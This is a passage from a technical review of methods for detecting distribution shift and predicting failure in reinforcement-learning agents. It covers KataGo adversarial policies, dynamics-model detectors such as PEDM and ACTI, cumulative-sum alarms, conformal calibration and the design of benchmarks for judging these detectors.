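The first network learned to request help when the coin was visible. The second tended to request it near ledges, where the coin often was in these levels. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the policy's features don't represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could reach the coin by always running right, so it didn't need to recognise it. A detector that uses only these features therefore can't tell when the coin is misplaced.

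### Certain of winning

These agents are small, but highly capable systems can also be confident in states where they are about to fail. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, learns by playing against itself. One part of its network estimates its probability of winning, and it searches through possible continuations to help choose each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million, although human amateurs could beat the opponent.

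KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of such a game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring, which is too late for a fallback. In some games it swung wildly before settling on defeat. The network's internal activity differed between positions with a complete ring and nearly identical ones with a broken ring, so a probe trained on failures might provide a warning when the win estimate does not.

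The rules of Go allow these positions, but KataGo almost never produced them when playing against itself. They show that a superhuman program can be confidently wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary games, because the opponent steers towards them deliberately. Rare patterns can also cause errors without an attacker. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports inaccurate value estimates on a textbook problem in which a player sacrifices stones to capture others in return, and suggests that the network had seen too few such patterns in training.

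KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo, but after the opponent was trained further, it won 47% of games against that version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested further defenses by training new opponents against each one.

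| Repair | Positions examined per move | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against improving opponents | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other opponents still used rings. The repairs made attacks harder, though. A second opponent was trained against the program from the nine rounds, but from an earlier starting point. It won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when the program examined 4,096.

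Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any attack that stayed the same, but the repaired programs failed again when the details changed. The new rings differed from the old ones mainly in size, location and the stones inside them, and a human can defend against all of them about equally easily.

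## Can a model of the world's dynamics show that the world has changed?

Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to push one-kilogram boxes, and someone gives it a box that looks the same but weighs 20 kilograms. The camera images before and after a push both look ordinary, because boxes often stood in both places during training. A lookup in the training data could report both as seen states. Only the transition between them is abnormal, because a push that used to move the box 20 centimetres now moves it about one centimetre.

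A *dynamics model* is a network trained on recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. If the world still works as it did in training, the prediction should be roughly right, so a large error is evidence of a change. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble of these models can't replace comparing their predictions with the outcome. When the robot first pushes the heavy box, the state and action are both familiar, so all the networks predict 20 centimetres, and the error can be detected only from how far the box actually moves.

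### A thousand guesses per step

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector on this idea and called it PEDM, for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. It works in four steps:

1. The trained policy runs in the normal environment for 50 episodes, and engineers record every transition.
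2. Five networks learn from different random samples of these transitions. For each number in the next state, a network outputs a mean and a variance, which describe a bell curve of likely values.
3. During operation, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network and compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows.
4. The smallest of the 1,000 errors is the score.

If $s_i$ is number $i$ of the $n$ numbers in the actual next state, and $\hat s_i^{(b,k)}$ the same number in sample $k$ from network $b$, the score is

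$$\min_{b,k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat s_i^{(b,k)} - s_i\big)^2$$

One sample close to the outcome is therefore enough for a transition to count as normal. This helps in places like the icy corridor, where the networks learn a wide bell curve and some samples land near wherever the mouse ends up. But a wide curve can also make a change harder to detect. Suppose a ball in training always bounced one metre to the left or right. The best-fitting bell curve is centred between the two, so if the ball later stops dead, many samples will land near that outcome even though it never occurred in training. Haider and colleagues also note that with enough samples, some will land near almost any outcome, although they saw no sign of this with 200 per network.

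PEDM was tested on simulated robots by changing the mass of the body, altering the actions before they took effect, or applying an outside force. The tasks were CartPole, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), and Pusher and Reacher (both robot arms). The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing transitions after a change from those before it.

| Task | Severe changes | Changes of about 1% | Disagreement as the score instead of error |
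|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Reacher | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The small changes hardly affected the policy's reward, so Haider and colleagues consider it acceptable to miss them. By the same standard, some detections were unnecessary, since even the severe changes in CartPole reduced the reward by only 2%. An accurate alarm there would mostly have interrupted a policy that still performed well.

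### Patterns over several steps

An older detector, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), predicts further ahead. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) gave it a memory of earlier observations and fed its predictions back in as inputs, so that it could forecast 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The score is the average error of 40 sampled forecasts. A slowly drifting sensor barely affects a one-step prediction, but the gap between forecast and observation can become visible over 20 steps. Danesh and Fern argue that a longer forecast also delays the alarm by at least the length of the forecast. This seems too pessimistic for abrupt changes, since a forecast made before the change can turn out wrong right after it.

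RIQN's average AUROC on sensor faults was between 0.91 and 0.95 in seven tasks. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce these results, and RIQN scored only 0.42 to 0.67 in their own tests with severe changes. One likely reason is that RIQN doesn't receive the agent's actions. If wind pushes a cart to the left and the policy pushes back, the cart may stay where it normally would. A model given the policy's action predicts that the cart will move right, so the wind shows up as a prediction error, but a model given only positions has nothing unusual to detect.

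PEDM has the opposite weakness, because it scores each transition separately. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that dirt on a lens causes similar errors in one image after another. To imitate this, they added noise to every episode. At a random moment, they changed only the noise's pattern over time, so that each error resembled an earlier one. PEDM's detection performance was close to chance in most of these tests.

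Their own detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each number in the state and calculates hundreds of features, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An *isolation forest* then scores the features. It splits the normal data at random until each point is alone, and a new point is suspicious if it takes few splits to separate. DEXTER averages these scores over all the numbers in the state.

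*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 features with two: the average of the ten values and a measure of how close the last value is to the other nine. Training took about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. The table gives the average AUROC over twelve tests of each kind in CartPole and Reacher.

| Where the correlated noise enters | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
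| The agent's observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| The state of the environment | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why such simple features can detect correlated noise. Averaging is probably much of the reason. If independent errors have a standard deviation of 1, they largely cancel over ten steps, and their average has a standard deviation of 0.32. If each error instead keeps 95% of the previous one and the overall spread is the same, the average has a standard deviation of 0.92. Large average errors then become common, even though no single reading is unusual.

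PEDM is still much better at detecting abrupt changes in physics. In Reacher, its AUROC was at least 0.95 for four of the five kinds of severe change, while DEEDEE's never exceeded 0.72. Oddly, DEXTER scored higher in CartPole on 1% changes than on severe ones for all five kinds. It may have responded partly to something other than the change, such as the ordinary drift of scores during an episode, which has inflated many results in this field.

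### Adding up small errors

A change can raise the error at every step without ever producing one large enough for an alarm. A *cumulative sum* deals with this by keeping a running total of the excess. If $e_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\nu$ the normal error and $k$ a slack that absorbs ordinary variation, the total is

$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

and the alarm goes off when $g_t$ reaches a level $h$. Suppose the normal error is 1.0, the slack 0.5 and the alarm level 4. In normal operation, each step subtracts 0.5, so the total stays at 0. If the heavy box raises the error to a steady 2.5, each step adds 1.0.

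| Step after the change | Error | Running total | Cumulative alarm | Alarm if one error exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | no | no |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | no | no |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | no | no |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | yes | no |

The single-step alarm never goes off, however long the change lasts, but a single stray error of 4.4 would trigger it. The same error would raise the running total to only 2.9, and the total would return to 0 after six normal steps.

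If the error rises to a constant $e$, the delay is about $h/(e - \nu - k)$ steps. A rise to 1.6 therefore takes 40 steps to detect, and the alarm never detects a rise to 1.4, because the slack absorbs it. Reducing the slack makes the alarm more sensitive but lets ordinary variation build up.

PEDM's results in OOD-RL-Bench show that a single-step threshold can greatly delay an alarm. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874. Yet its alarm came an average of 272 steps after the change, out of a maximum possible delay of 334. The threshold was the highest error in a set of normal recordings, and most errors after the change were higher than normal but still below that threshold. Such a threshold also tends to rise as engineers collect more normal data. Haider and colleagues found that it worked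 badly for HalfCheetah, which had the longest recordings.

Nasvytis and colleagues added cumulative sums to both DEXTER and PEDM, aiming for alarms in only 1% of normal episodes. When CartPole's observations contained correlated noise, DEXTER took 13 to 23 steps on average to raise an alarm, while PEDM took 79 to 199. When CartPole's physics changed severely, PEDM took one to three steps and DEXTER took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

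### Predicting forwards and backwards

A large prediction error may also mean that a transition is hard to predict even in normal conditions. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove this difficulty by predicting in both directions. Their detector, ACTI, has a forward model $q_f$ that predicts the next state and a reverse model $q_r$ that predicts the previous one. It calculates

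$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty was meant to cancel out. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ is from its usual value at that point in a normal episode, and averages this number over the last 20 steps.

The researchers compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten policies in each. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. The best detectors outside its family were PEDM (0.917) and the prediction error of a single ordinary dynamics model (0.911). DEXTER scored 0.905. At a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal steps, ACTI had a false-alarm rate of 12.8%, compared with 22.0% for PEDM. ACTI also scored transitions over 100 times faster.

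But the reverse model was unnecessary. With the same adjustments, the forward model alone had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised its alarm about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend using it alone. The adjustments mattered more than the reverse model. For changes of medium size, averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but increased the alarm's delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The gain in AUROC is about as large as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which scores each step separately, so PEDM might match ACTI if its scores were averaged too.

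The main comparison is also weak evidence about changed physics, because three of its four faults only corrupted the recorded observations and the fourth was a stuck actuator. The researchers tested changed dynamics in some environments separately. When they scaled up the lander's movements, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.81 and PEDM 0.79. When they introduced the scaling gradually, ACTI had 0.72 and PEDM 0.73.

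### A guarantee about the wrong rate

Prashant and colleagues aim for a detector with a guaranteed detection rate. They train five *conditional variational autoencoders*, networks that compress and rebuild the next state, given the current one. The networks should rebuild a next state well if it often followed the current state in training. Their error should rise when the physics changes, but also when the agent reaches a state it rarely visited in training.

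The researchers tested these two cases separately. They compared their detector with PEDM and with UBOOD, Sedlmeier and colleagues' method, which scores uncertainty in the agent's value estimates. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Task | Rare states: Prashant and colleagues | Rare states: UBOOD | Changed physics: Prashant and colleagues | Changed physics: UBOOD | Changed physics: PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
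| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.583 | 0.632 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.376 | 0.853 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.696 | 0.614 | 0.700 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.647 |

UBOOD recognised rare states about as well as the new detector in three tasks, but was much worse at detecting changed physics. In Ant, it did worse than chance at this, so its uncertainty tended to be lower in the changed environment than in the normal one. The rarely visited states in the rare-state test were also unpredictable, so the test can't show which property the detectors responded to. When the researchers randomly altered the agent's actions instead of the physics, DEXTER did best in three of the four tasks.

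The claimed guarantee comes from *conformal calibration*. Engineers run the trained policy in the normal environment, record $n$ errors and sort them from smallest to largest. If a new normal error is equally likely to take any place in this order, the probability that it exceeds the error in position $j$, written $r_{(j)}$, is

$$P(e_{\text{new}} > r_{(j)}) \leq 1 - \frac{j}{n+1}$$

With 999 recorded errors and the 990th as the threshold, at most 1% of normal transitions raise an alarm. This holds however bad the model is, but it limits only the false-alarm rate. The calibration data contain no OOD transitions, so we can't use them to estimate how large the errors on such transitions will be.

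Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim a guaranteed detection rate of $1-\delta$ when the threshold is the error a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the sorted list. For a 95% guarantee, $\delta$ is 0.05, so about 95% of normal errors also exceed the threshold. OOD transitions would exceed it at least as often if their errors were generally at least as large as normal ones. This assumption is plausible for many changes, but it may not hold when a robot's motors fail, because the robot may stand still and its next state may be easier to rebuild than a running robot's.

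Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee has little value by itself, because an alarm that went off at random in 95% of all steps would have the same detection rate. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms. To reduce them, their detector raises an alarm only when all five errors reach the threshold. This also reduces detections. If each error independently has a 95% chance of reaching the threshold, all five reach it only 77% of the time.

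Engineers can guarantee detection only if they assume a minimum size for the change. Suppose a dynamics model's prediction is within a distance $\tau$ of the normal outcome in 99% of cases, and a change moves every outcome by at least $m$. In that 99% of cases, the error after the change is at least $m - \tau$. If $m > 2\tau$, the error is greater than $\tau$, so a threshold of $\tau$ flags at least 99% of the changed transitions. If $\tau$ is 1 millimetre, the guarantee covers any change that moves a robot more than 2 millimetres off course at each step. It doesn't cover smaller changes, and it applies only where the model's normal accuracy is known.

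### Steps are not independent cases

The limit on false alarms depends on the errors being *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. Errors from steps in one episode don't meet this condition. For example, a lander's errors may be small in the air and large at touchdown, so a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% over whole episodes could produce almost all its false alarms at touchdown, where a needless fallback may be most dangerous. Prashant and colleagues calibrate on successive steps of a running policy, so their errors aren't exchangeable.

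Engineers can set the alarm threshold using one number per episode, its largest prediction error. If the policy is fixed and each episode starts independently from the same source, these largest errors are exchangeable across episodes. If the threshold is the highest of them from 99 normal episodes, a new normal episode has at most a 1% chance of raising any false alarms. A threshold this high would miss small lasting changes, but engineers can detect those by applying the same method to the highest value that a cumulative sum of the errors reaches in each episode. Nasvytis and colleagues set their alarm level in essentially this way.

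As with the distance scores, the 1% applies to new mazes only if the calibration episodes take place in mazes kept out of training.

### Familiar physics in an unfamiliar place

A dynamics model can miss a change in the world that leaves its predictions accurate. Suppose a wheeled robot leaves its factory through an open door and drives across a car park with the same smooth concrete. If its state consists of position, heading and speed, a good model can still predict every movement, so prediction error won't reveal the change. Yet the robot is far outside anything its training source would produce, and its policy may not work among cars.

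A detector that relies on a dynamics model's prediction errors misses more unfamiliar actions as the model generalises better. When Wang and colleagues replaced the dynamics model in their offline method with copies from earlier in its training, the agents did worse. They take this as evidence that the fully trained model had learned regularities that hold beyond its data, and could predict the results of moderately unfamiliar actions. Their method needs such predictions, but a detector that used the same model's errors would give those actions low scores.

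Mittag and colleagues identified this gap and tried to close it with an *occupancy score*, the Mahalanobis distance of the current state and action from those in normal operation. Adding this score to ACTI did not improve the AUROC and delayed the alarm by about five steps. The score may still be useful, because all their faults disturbed the observations or the way actions took effect, and none put an agent in an unfamiliar state where everything still worked normally.

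Keeping the two scores separate would be more informative than adding them together:

| | The next state is as predicted | The next state is not as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state and action | Normal operation | The world has probably changed, as with the heavy box |
| Unfamiliar state or action | The physics is probably the same, as in the car park | Either the world has changed or the model is inaccurate here |

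The blind spot can be useful. In maze 1,001, a model that has learned how walls stop the mouse predicts each move correctly, so it gives no needless warning while the mouse finds the cheese. But it also gives no warning in maze 1,002, where the mouse goes back and forth in a dead end. A dynamics model would likewise miss the change in CoinRun after the researchers moved the coin, because the physics is the same whether the agent collects the coin or runs past it.

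## Do novelty alarms catch the failures that matter?

Engineers can judge a detector by whether it detects a change or by whether it warns of harm in time to prevent it. Most of the AUROCs for dynamics models measure only change detection. In 2024, Haider and colleagues applied both tests to the same simulated robot arm and got very different results.

### A robot arm with the wrong box

The arm has to use a two-fingered gripper to pick up a box from a table and move it to a target. Its policy receives 25 numbers that describe the target and the positions and movements of the gripper and the box, but no camera images. The box and target start in new places in every episode, and the trained policy succeeds about 99% of the time.

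The researchers kept the policy fixed and ran it for 100 episodes under normal conditions and 100 with each of five changes. They counted an episode as dangerous if the arm dropped the box from more than 10 centimetres.

| Change | Successes | Episodes with a dangerous drop | Drops that a timely fallback could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box starts near the edges of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 |
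| Box weighs 20 times as much | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box moves by itself | 44 | 68 | 27 |
| Box is twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |

The researchers treated all five changes as out of distribution, yet the policy handled some far better than others. Some dangerous episodes also counted as successes. With the heavy box, 30 episodes had a dangerous drop but only 18 failed, so in at least 12 the arm dropped the box and still completed the task.

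Haider and colleagues fitted three detectors to 100 normal episodes. One measures the distance to the nearest recorded state, another forecasts several steps ahead, and the third, PEDM, scores the errors of a dynamics model. To test whether the detectors could detect the changes, the researchers labelled every step of the changed episodes as OOD. All three had an average AUROC of about 0.9.

For the other test, they had to work out how early an alarm must come. They recreated the starting conditions of each dangerous episode and replayed the policy up to the step just before the drop, where a fallback that holds the arm still took over. If the box still fell, they replayed the episode with the fallback starting one step earlier, and repeated this until the fallback prevented the drop. On average, the fallback had to start 10 steps before the drop when the box began near the edges, and 19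 steps before it when the box was heavy.

An alarm now counted as correct only if it came by this last moment. The researchers set each threshold so that 99% of normal validation steps would pass. The table shows averages over the five changes.

| Detector | AUROC for noticing the change | Dangerous drops caught in time | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest recorded state | 0.90 | 52% | 85% |
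| Forecast of several steps | 0.89 | 55% | 84% |
| PEDM | 0.90 | 65% | 81% |

The false-alarm rates appear to cover only episodes in which the box had changed but no dangerous drop occurred. A perfect change detector would therefore have a false-alarm rate of 100%, because the same alarms that improve its AUROC count as errors here. The scoring is also stricter in dangerous episodes, where an alarm counts as correct only if it comes before a deadline, while an alarm at any step of a harmless episode counts as false.

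The detection rates seem to include drops that no alarm could have prevented. When the box moved by itself, the fallback could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops, probably because the box can slide off the table whatever the arm does. If the rates do include the unpreventable drops, even a perfect detector could reach only 40% for this change and about 84% on average over the five changes. A different fallback, such as lowering the box gently, would change these limits and the time available for a warning.

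The heavy box is detectable only once the arm tries to move it. The nearest-state detector caught 10% of the drops in time, while PEDM caught 43%. The nearest-state detector did best when the box started near the edges, because the unusual position is visible from the first step. It caught 11 of the 12 drops but also raised an alarm in 86% of the harmless episodes.

Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific". That fairly describes how the detectors respond to change, but they weren't very sensitive as warnings of danger. Even PEDM missed about a third of the drops or reported them too late. The researchers tested only one threshold per detector, so a higher one might give a better balance.

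### Outside the data or outside the model's competence

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe the same problem for image classifiers. They distinguish inputs outside the distribution from inputs outside the *model's scope*. If $f(x)$ is a network's answer to input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, the scope is

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

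The scope is specific to each network. Two networks trained on the same data have the same training distribution, but their scopes will probably differ.

A detector that flags out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can reject correct answers when the network generalises to those inputs, and accept wrong answers when the network fails on ordinary ones. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, a network correctly classifies 93.7% of ordinary photographs, 80.4% when their brightness is doubled and 55.2% when it is tripled.

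Suppose half of the photographs are ordinary and half have the threefold increase in brightness. A perfect OOD detector would flag all the brightened photographs and no others. It would catch 88% of the network's errors, but 55% of its alarms would be false, meaning that the network got those photographs right. With the twofold increase, it would catch only 76% of the errors, and 80% of its alarms would be false.

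Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector in 54 combinations of networks and OOD images. The detector did best when the OOD images showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, since every answer to those images was wrong. Even then, it missed over 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones. The researchers also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were judged on detecting OOD images or errors.

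Some researchers recommend testing detectors only on whether they catch errors. This makes sense if the alarm is used to decide whether to stop the agent. But engineers also need to know what caused a failure to fix it, since a dirty lens needs cleaning, while a new maze that the mouse can't solve calls for more training. Errors are also harder to define for a policy than for a classifier. A classifier's answer is immediately right or wrong, whereas a mouse can take a wrong turn, go back and still reach the cheese.

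Developers normally fit a detector to all the training data, including examples that the network gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues removed these examples, one detector caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct. This finding should carry over easily to the mouse. It would mean leaving out maze 640, where the mouse circled near the start throughout training, so that the detector doesn't learn that circling there is normal.

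### Scores that rise without a fault

Even testing whether a detector notices a change is difficult. In OOD-RL-Bench, a simulated spacecraft landing lasts up to 500 steps, and a fault begins at step 166. Comparing scores before and after that step in the same episode doesn't isolate the fault's effect, because scores can also rise during a normal landing, for example if touchdown is harder to predict than flight.

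A detector that used the current step number as its score would have an AUROC of 1, because every step after the fault would score higher than every step before it. Yet the detector would receive no information about the spacecraft.

Mittag and colleagues avoid this with *matched-time scoring*. For each episode with a fault, they run a second episode with the same random seed but no fault, and compare the scores at the same time steps. The fake detector gives both episodes identical scores, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

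One real detector, which measures how quickly similar stretches of movement diverge, was almost as bad. Its average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under matched-time scoring, while PEDM's fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. Another test used normal episodes with everything after step 166 labelled as faulty. The divergence detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on these imaginary faults, and PEDM and four others had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. A density-based detector's AUROC was 0.38 because its scores tended to fall during a landing, so the ordinary test can also make a detector look worse than it is.

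In the follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues repeated this check with fifteen detectors in six environments. Eight of the detectors, including PEDM and the researchers' own ACTI, falsely detected a change in normal episodes. In a pilot study with one policy and the ordinary comparison, giving a detector the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With matched-time scoring and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.01.

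Matched-time scoring corrects the test, but a deployed robot can't use it to correct its alarm because it has no fault-free copy of the same run to compare against. ACTI deals with drift by comparing each score with the usual score at that time step. This raised alarms about 16 steps sooner on average than using one normal range for the whole episode. It should work well when every episode follows a similar schedule. It may help less in mazes, because after 20 moves the mouse may have nearly finished one maze and barely started another.

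### No separate class for new levels

The robot-arm study and both of Mittag and colleagues' studies compare normal episodes with deliberately changed ones. None compares training levels with new levels from the same source. Many of the normal episodes are strictly new, because the box starts in a different place in each robot-arm episode. But the arm's policy trained on a practically unlimited number of starting positions, so it has little difficulty with new ones.

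The arm failed in only one of its 100 normal episodes, so a perfect change detector would have caught 215 of its 216 failures across all 600 episodes, although it would also have interrupted 285 successes. Such a detector would be worse at predicting failure for a policy with less training. For the agent that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 1,000 mazes, it would have missed every failure in new mazes from the same generator.

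*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what is missing. It sorts runs of policies learned from demonstrations into four groups, according to whether the researchers had changed the scene and whether the robot succeeded. It focuses mostly on successes in changed scenes and failures in unchanged ones. A good failure detector should score the failures higher, whereas a pure OOD detector would score the successes higher. But the paper doesn't separate unchanged scenes that were in the training data from new ones.

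### How to build a three-way test

Engineers can build a test that covers all three origins in a game such as Maze, where they control the generator and can keep the training data. If the policy trains on mazes 1 to 1,000, they could use mazes 1,001 to 1,500 to set the detector's threshold and reserve mazes 1,501 to 2,000 for the test.

| Class | How to produce it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | Run the finished policy in mazes 1 to 1,000 | The state is in the stored training data |
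| Unseen, in distribution | Run the policy in mazes 1,501 to 2,000 | The maze doesn't repeat a training maze |
| Out of distribution | Run the policy in both sets of mazes with moving walls or camera noise | The training setup could not have produced the change |

The checks matter because a maze's number alone doesn't determine a state's class. Training mazes contain squares that the policy never visited, and the smallest mazes have so few possible layouts that some new mazes will repeat training mazes.

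Engineers should introduce the changes in both old and new mazes. If they added camera noise only to new mazes, a detector could score well by flagging every new maze, even if it couldn't detect the noise. Some changes, such as a grid larger than the generator ever makes, require a new maze, so these need a separate comparison with ordinary new mazes.

Each class also needs both successes and failures. If the policy solves every new maze, the test can't show whether a detector can tell the new mazes the policy can handle from those it can't. Engineers can control the failure rate by changing the number of training mazes. Cobbe and colleagues' results suggest that training on 1,000 mazes would leave plenty of failures, but training on 128,000 would leave almost none. Training several policies on different numbers of mazes would show whether the detector still works as the policy improves.

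Every state needs one label for its origin and another for whether the policy acts well from there. The origin label comes from the stored training data, the maze number and a record of any change. For the second label, engineers using a simulator can save the state, run the policy from it 20 times and record the share of successes. This is more reliable than one run if the policy chooses its actions partly at random.

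Failed episodes need a record of the last step at which a fallback could have helped. If the fallback is a search program that takes control of the mouse, this is the last step from which the program can still reach the cheese before time runs out. Changes that begin partway through an episode need a recorded starting step and a matching episode without the change.

Engineers should decide how strong to make the test changes before they run any detectors. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's AUROC for scaled-up movements rose from 0.61 to 0.93 as the scaling increased, so researchers could make the same detector look poor or excellent by choosing the strength afterwards. In the follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues chose the strengths by measuring how much each fault altered the recorded data. They had to drop 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, in some cases because a stronger setting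 had a smaller effect. They kept only four kinds of fault in all six environments.

Some kinds of change should also stay hidden until the final test, so that developers can't tune a detector to them. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does this for robot policies that follow written instructions. It trains supervised detectors on two of four kinds of noise and tests them on the other two.

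Results from too few episodes can be very imprecise. When the box started near the edges, PEDM caught 9 of the 12 dangerous drops (75%), but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. About 400 independent episodes in each group would reduce the margin of error to at most 5 percentage points. Episodes from one policy aren't fully independent, because they share that policy's behavior and the detectors fitted to its data. Mittag and colleagues therefore treat each of their ten policies per environment as a single observation when they calculate uncertainty.

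### What to report

The most informative result would be the share of cases that raise an alarm for each combination of origin and outcome. Three ideal detectors would produce these patterns:

| Case | Perfect novelty detector | Perfect OOD detector | Perfect failure detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, policy acts well | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Seen, policy acts badly | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
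| Unseen in distribution, policy acts well | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Unseen in distribution, policy acts badly | alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Out of distribution, policy acts well | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Out of distribution, policy acts badly | alarm | alarm | alarm |

A real detector's alarm rates would show which of these it most resembles. A single AUROC for predicting failure could hide this. Suppose a test has 500 ordinary new mazes, in which the policy fails 30% of the time, and 500 OOD mazes, in which it fails 70% of the time. A perfect OOD detector has an AUROC of 0.70 across all 1,000 mazes. Within either class, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every maze in the class the same score. Engineers should therefore report how well a detector separates success from failure within each class, as well as how well it separates the classes.

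They also need to report timing. Römer and colleagues propose a measure called *timestep-wise accuracy*, which gives more credit for earlier warnings:

$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i \in \text{caught}}\left(1 - \frac{t_i}{T}\right) + \text{TNR}\right]$$

Here $N_{\text{fail}}$ is the number of failed runs, $t_i$ the time of the alarm in run $i$, $T$ the time limit, and TNR the share of successful runs without an alarm. A detector scores 0.5 if it raises an alarm at the first step of every run, if it never raises an alarm, or if it flags every failed run and no successful ones but only at the last step. The measure doesn't depend on when it becomes too late to prevent the failure, so engineers should also report the share of failures caught before that point, as in the robot-arm study.

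Every measure needs simple baselines. One is the fake detector that reports the step number, which would score well on a test that rewards drift. Another is random alarms, raised as often as the detector's own. These did surprisingly well in Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun tests.

Finally, the value of an alarm depends on what help costs. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, test agents that can hand control to an expert and take it back. If $R$ is the reward for a step and $\bar R$ the expert's average reward per step, each step under the expert's control earns

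$$R - \alpha \bar R$$

where $\alpha$ sets the price of help between 0 and 1. At a price of 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert earns about 0 on average. The researchers measure performance across a range of prices, so a detector can't win just because one price happens to suit it.

One proposed way to choose between detectors and thresholds without using the test levels is to train a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks, then let it attempt the full set of training tasks with the original agent as its expert. Thresholds that help the weaker copy ask the original for help at the right moments may also help the original ask a real expert for help in new conditions. To decide how weak the copy should be, engineers need a rough idea of how well the original will perform in those conditions.

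The researchers used this procedure to compare 23 methods, including OOD detectors, in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all of them performed substantially worse than a policy trained with access to the expert and the test conditions.

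## Can failure be predicted directly?

Engineers who mainly want to know whether a policy will succeed can skip classifying its states as seen, unseen or out-of-distribution. They can run the policy several times in a new setting and count its failures, or train a model to recognise signs of failure during a run.

### Breaking a guarantee

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, count failures. They call a new setting out of distribution only if the policy does worse there on average than in its training source. By this definition, a dirty lens that made no difference to the policy's performance would be in distribution. Their method has four steps:

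1. Engineers give every trial a cost between 0 and 1. In a grasping task, the cost is 0 if the robot arm lifts the object properly and 1 if it doesn't.
2. They train the policy on environments drawn independently from one source, such as 500 simulated mugs, and calculate an upper limit on its average cost over the whole source. The limit is the average cost in training plus an allowance for luck, which shrinks as the number of environments grows.
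3. They try the policy a few times in the new setting and average the costs.
4. They raise an alarm if this average is so far above the limit that chance is an unlikely explanation.

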